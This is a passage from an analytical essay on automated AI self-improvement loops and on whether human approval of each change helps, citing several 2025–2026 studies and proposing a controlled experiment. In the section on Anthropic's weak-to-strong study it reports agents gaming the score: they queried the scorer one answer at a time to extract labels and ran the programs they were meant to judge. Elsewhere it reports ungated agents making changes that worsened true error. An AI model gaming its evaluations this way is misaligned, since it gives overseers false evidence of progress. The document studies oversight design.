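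An earlier system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer in one respect, because its coding agent rewrote its own code. Software kept every version that could still edit code and was more likely to choose high-scoring versions as the basis for new ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

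For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the same process with the original agent making all the changes. The gains soon tapered off, which is some evidence that the later agents had become better at improving agents. In another comparison, the system kept only its latest working version and did worse, because one bad change hampered the changes after it.

Here too, an approver who refused every change that lowered the score could have done harm. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so refusing those changes would have ended that line. People confined the agents to a sandbox, monitored their performance and code, and kept the procedure for choosing parents fixed, so the agents couldn't edit it. As with AIDE², the underlying model stayed the same.

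### Nine agents and a score they could query

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, the agents were working on training methods for other models. A small, weak model labelled examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model learned from those labels. The agents had to find a way for the larger model to do nearly as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

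share recovered = (larger model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and training on correct answers gave 80%, a recovered share of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%. The two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 cumulative hours.

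The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The researchers were tuning four existing methods, and would have spent about 112 hours at eight hours a day. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so they could use test scores to guide their search. A fairer test is whether their methods work on new data. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but the second-best, which recovered 0.75 on mathematics, made the code results worse.

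People still made choices that shaped the agents' work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the company chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success. Staff also selected the models and data, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and recovered just under 0.69 of the gap, a little less than three times the human share. The directions therefore appear to have increased the share recovered by more than 0.25, although Anthropic compared only one team of nine agents in each condition.

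The agents also cheated in ways the research team had not predicted. Some changed their answer to one test question at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. People found and disqualified such entries, so a form of human approval remained, but it applied to finished results instead of individual steps. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

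The experiment wasn't a self-improvement loop, because it didn't improve any later Claude model. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, but the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it was a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. The method that recovered 0.97 may therefore not have been tested at production scale. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method they tried poorly, so this one failure is weak evidence about the others.

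### A month with a person steering

In the virtual cell campaign, a person was involved on nearly every day of the search. Wang and colleagues classified all 302 messages the researcher typed and found that 178 steered the work, with a median length of ten words. The rest were administrative messages or requests for reports.

Besides pointing out the stuck metric, the researcher helped mostly by directing the system to new sources of information. On day 12, the researcher asked the agents to research more widely, which led them to read the official grader's public code. Later changes based on that code raised the score by 0.0191. After the researcher allowed the agents to add new datasets, the score rose by 0.0082. Detailed technical advice helped less. One method the researcher recommended passed every local test but then lowered the official score by 0.0054.

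The agents kept following some rules, such as "submit nothing unrequested", after hearing them once. But the researcher asked 14 times for idle processors to be put to use, including four times after the system had a tool for doing so. Up to day 10, the researcher sent about 11.5 steering messages for each 0.01 of improvement. From day 22 on, that rose to 19.1 messages, partly because later gains were smaller.

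The campaign contains a rough test of removing approval. Until day 21, the researcher had to approve each new run of experiments. From then on, the system launched runs itself and had a standing rule to use both official submissions every day. Of the submissions that the team expected to improve the score, 10 of 15 (67%) set a new record before the change and 13 of 21 (62%) did afterwards. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Experiments were running 96% of the time after the change, up from 76%.

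The end of approval can't be credited with all of that, because the developers released a major update to the search software on the same day, and the system had also become better at recovering from failures. Wang and colleagues call such before-and-after comparisons observational and say that a campaign of this length can't be repeated as a controlled study. The effect of the researcher's messages is uncertain for the same reason. A gain that followed a message might have come anyway, and the longest stretch without a message, about 21 hours, produced a combination of changes that set a new record.

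*Pando* (2026) includes a similar log for an agent doing interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. The agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours, and none pointed it towards any of its nine breakthroughs. One input approved editing files outside the agent's own program, which made an early technique possible. The most consequential input was a suggestion to try radical approaches, which ended a plateau. As in the cell campaign, there was no second run without human input to compare against.

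### Loops with and without a gate

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a controlled comparison in which AI agents repaired a faulty credit-screening process with and without an automatic gate that measured each proposal's errors. With the gate, the process accepted 144 changes over 90 runs, and none made the screening less accurate. Without it, the same agents, given the same data, made 309 changes that increased the true error. In one setting, the ungated process ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false alarm rate looked ideal.

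The agents kept loosening the screen because false alarms were easy to see and most missed cases were not. When the visible failures pointed to the correct repair, the ungated process missed only a few more cases than an ideal one. A gate therefore matters most when the feedback is misleading. A person could serve as that gate, but only if she could see the missed cases. If she saw the same false alarms as the agents, she might approve the same changes.

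*HarnessX* (2026), a system that edits the software around AI agents, can request human approval for risky changes, but its developers didn't use this option in their experiments. Its automatic gate rejects any edit that causes a previously solved task to fail. In one experiment, the gate accepted five similar edits whose small side effects built up, and a sixth then lowered performance by 14%. Software or a person judging each change separately can miss such a problem. Someone who compared the current version with one from five rounds earlier would have had a better chance of noticing it.

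Direct tests of human involvement are rarer. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an AI system ran experiments to raise a model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The developers continued the same run with and without an expert's advice. The advised version reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the other was still at 23.33% when it reached its 12-hour limit. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is equivalent to one problem. The expert also only gave advice and did not approve or refuse changes.

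*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) has a more suitable design. It compares seven modes of one automated research pipeline, ranging from no human input, through approval at three checkpoints, to approval of every stage. Its developers argue that people help most at a few important decisions. But the pipeline produces research papers and doesn't rewrite itself, and in some modes people also contribute ideas.

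No published study appears to compare the same self-improvement loop with and without human approval. Zhang's software factory had no comparison group. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an agent trained a four-legged robot to walk, states that it has no controlled comparison of agent and human.

The unattended systems can't show what the engineers who approve changes at Google or Anthropic add, because researchers chose conditions in which approval was least necessary. AIDE² could run every candidate on its full set of tasks, and a bad rewrite wasted some money on computing. A company can't train a full-sized model to test each proposed change to its training code. It has to rely on smaller tests, and a mistake they miss could damage a training run that lasts for weeks. AIDE² shows that a loop can improve an agent without an approver when changes are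 cheap to test and errors are easy to discard.

### What a fair comparison needs

A suitable experiment would start many copies of one loop from the same version, with the same models, budget and evaluator. It would then treat the changes that pass the evaluator in four ways:

- **Automatic:** software accepts them all.
- **Approval:** a person accepts or refuses each one and does nothing else.
- **Random refusal:** software refuses the same share as the person does, chosen at random, after the same delay.
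- **Steering:** the person can also change the evaluator and suggest what to try next.

Comparing approval with automatic acceptance would show the total effect of the approval step. Comparing it with random refusal would show how much of that effect comes from the person's judgement, since refusing changes and waiting could each affect the result on their own. The steering group would show what people add beyond approval, which the cell campaign couldn't separate. Approvers could also be given stricter or looser instructions, much as *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) compares no gate with a strict gate and one that tolerates a fall of up to five percentage points.

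The experiment would also need several approvers, since one person might be unusually careful. Its final test should be one that the approvers had not seen and that had not been used in the loop. Having each group's final agent improve the same starting agent would show whether approval affects an agent's ability to make improvements as well as its score.

Repetition would be the main expense. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs roughly this many runs, where σ is the typical variation between runs and d is the difference in average results:

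n ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

If approval shifts the result by as much as runs typically vary, 16 runs per group are enough to detect the effect. If the effect is half as large, each group needs 64 runs. The company's counterfactual test would compare one approved copy with one automatic copy, which is one run per group.

Human time might be a smaller obstacle. In a loop like AIDE², an approver would have made only seven decisions in eight days, or about 112 over 16 runs. If the search had paused for eight hours before each decision, the run would have lasted 56 hours, or 29%, longer. Most of that delay would disappear if the search continued from the old version during each wait.

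The researchers could learn little about rare disasters from only 112 decisions. If one passing change in 1,000 were disastrous, the chance of seeing at least one would be only about 11%. The researchers would have to plant harmful changes in every group without telling the approvers, then count how many got through and measure how much damage they did later.

A company running such a test on its own training code could keep the unapproved changes in the separate copy and train only small models from each version. That would be affordable but might miss faults that appear only in large training runs.
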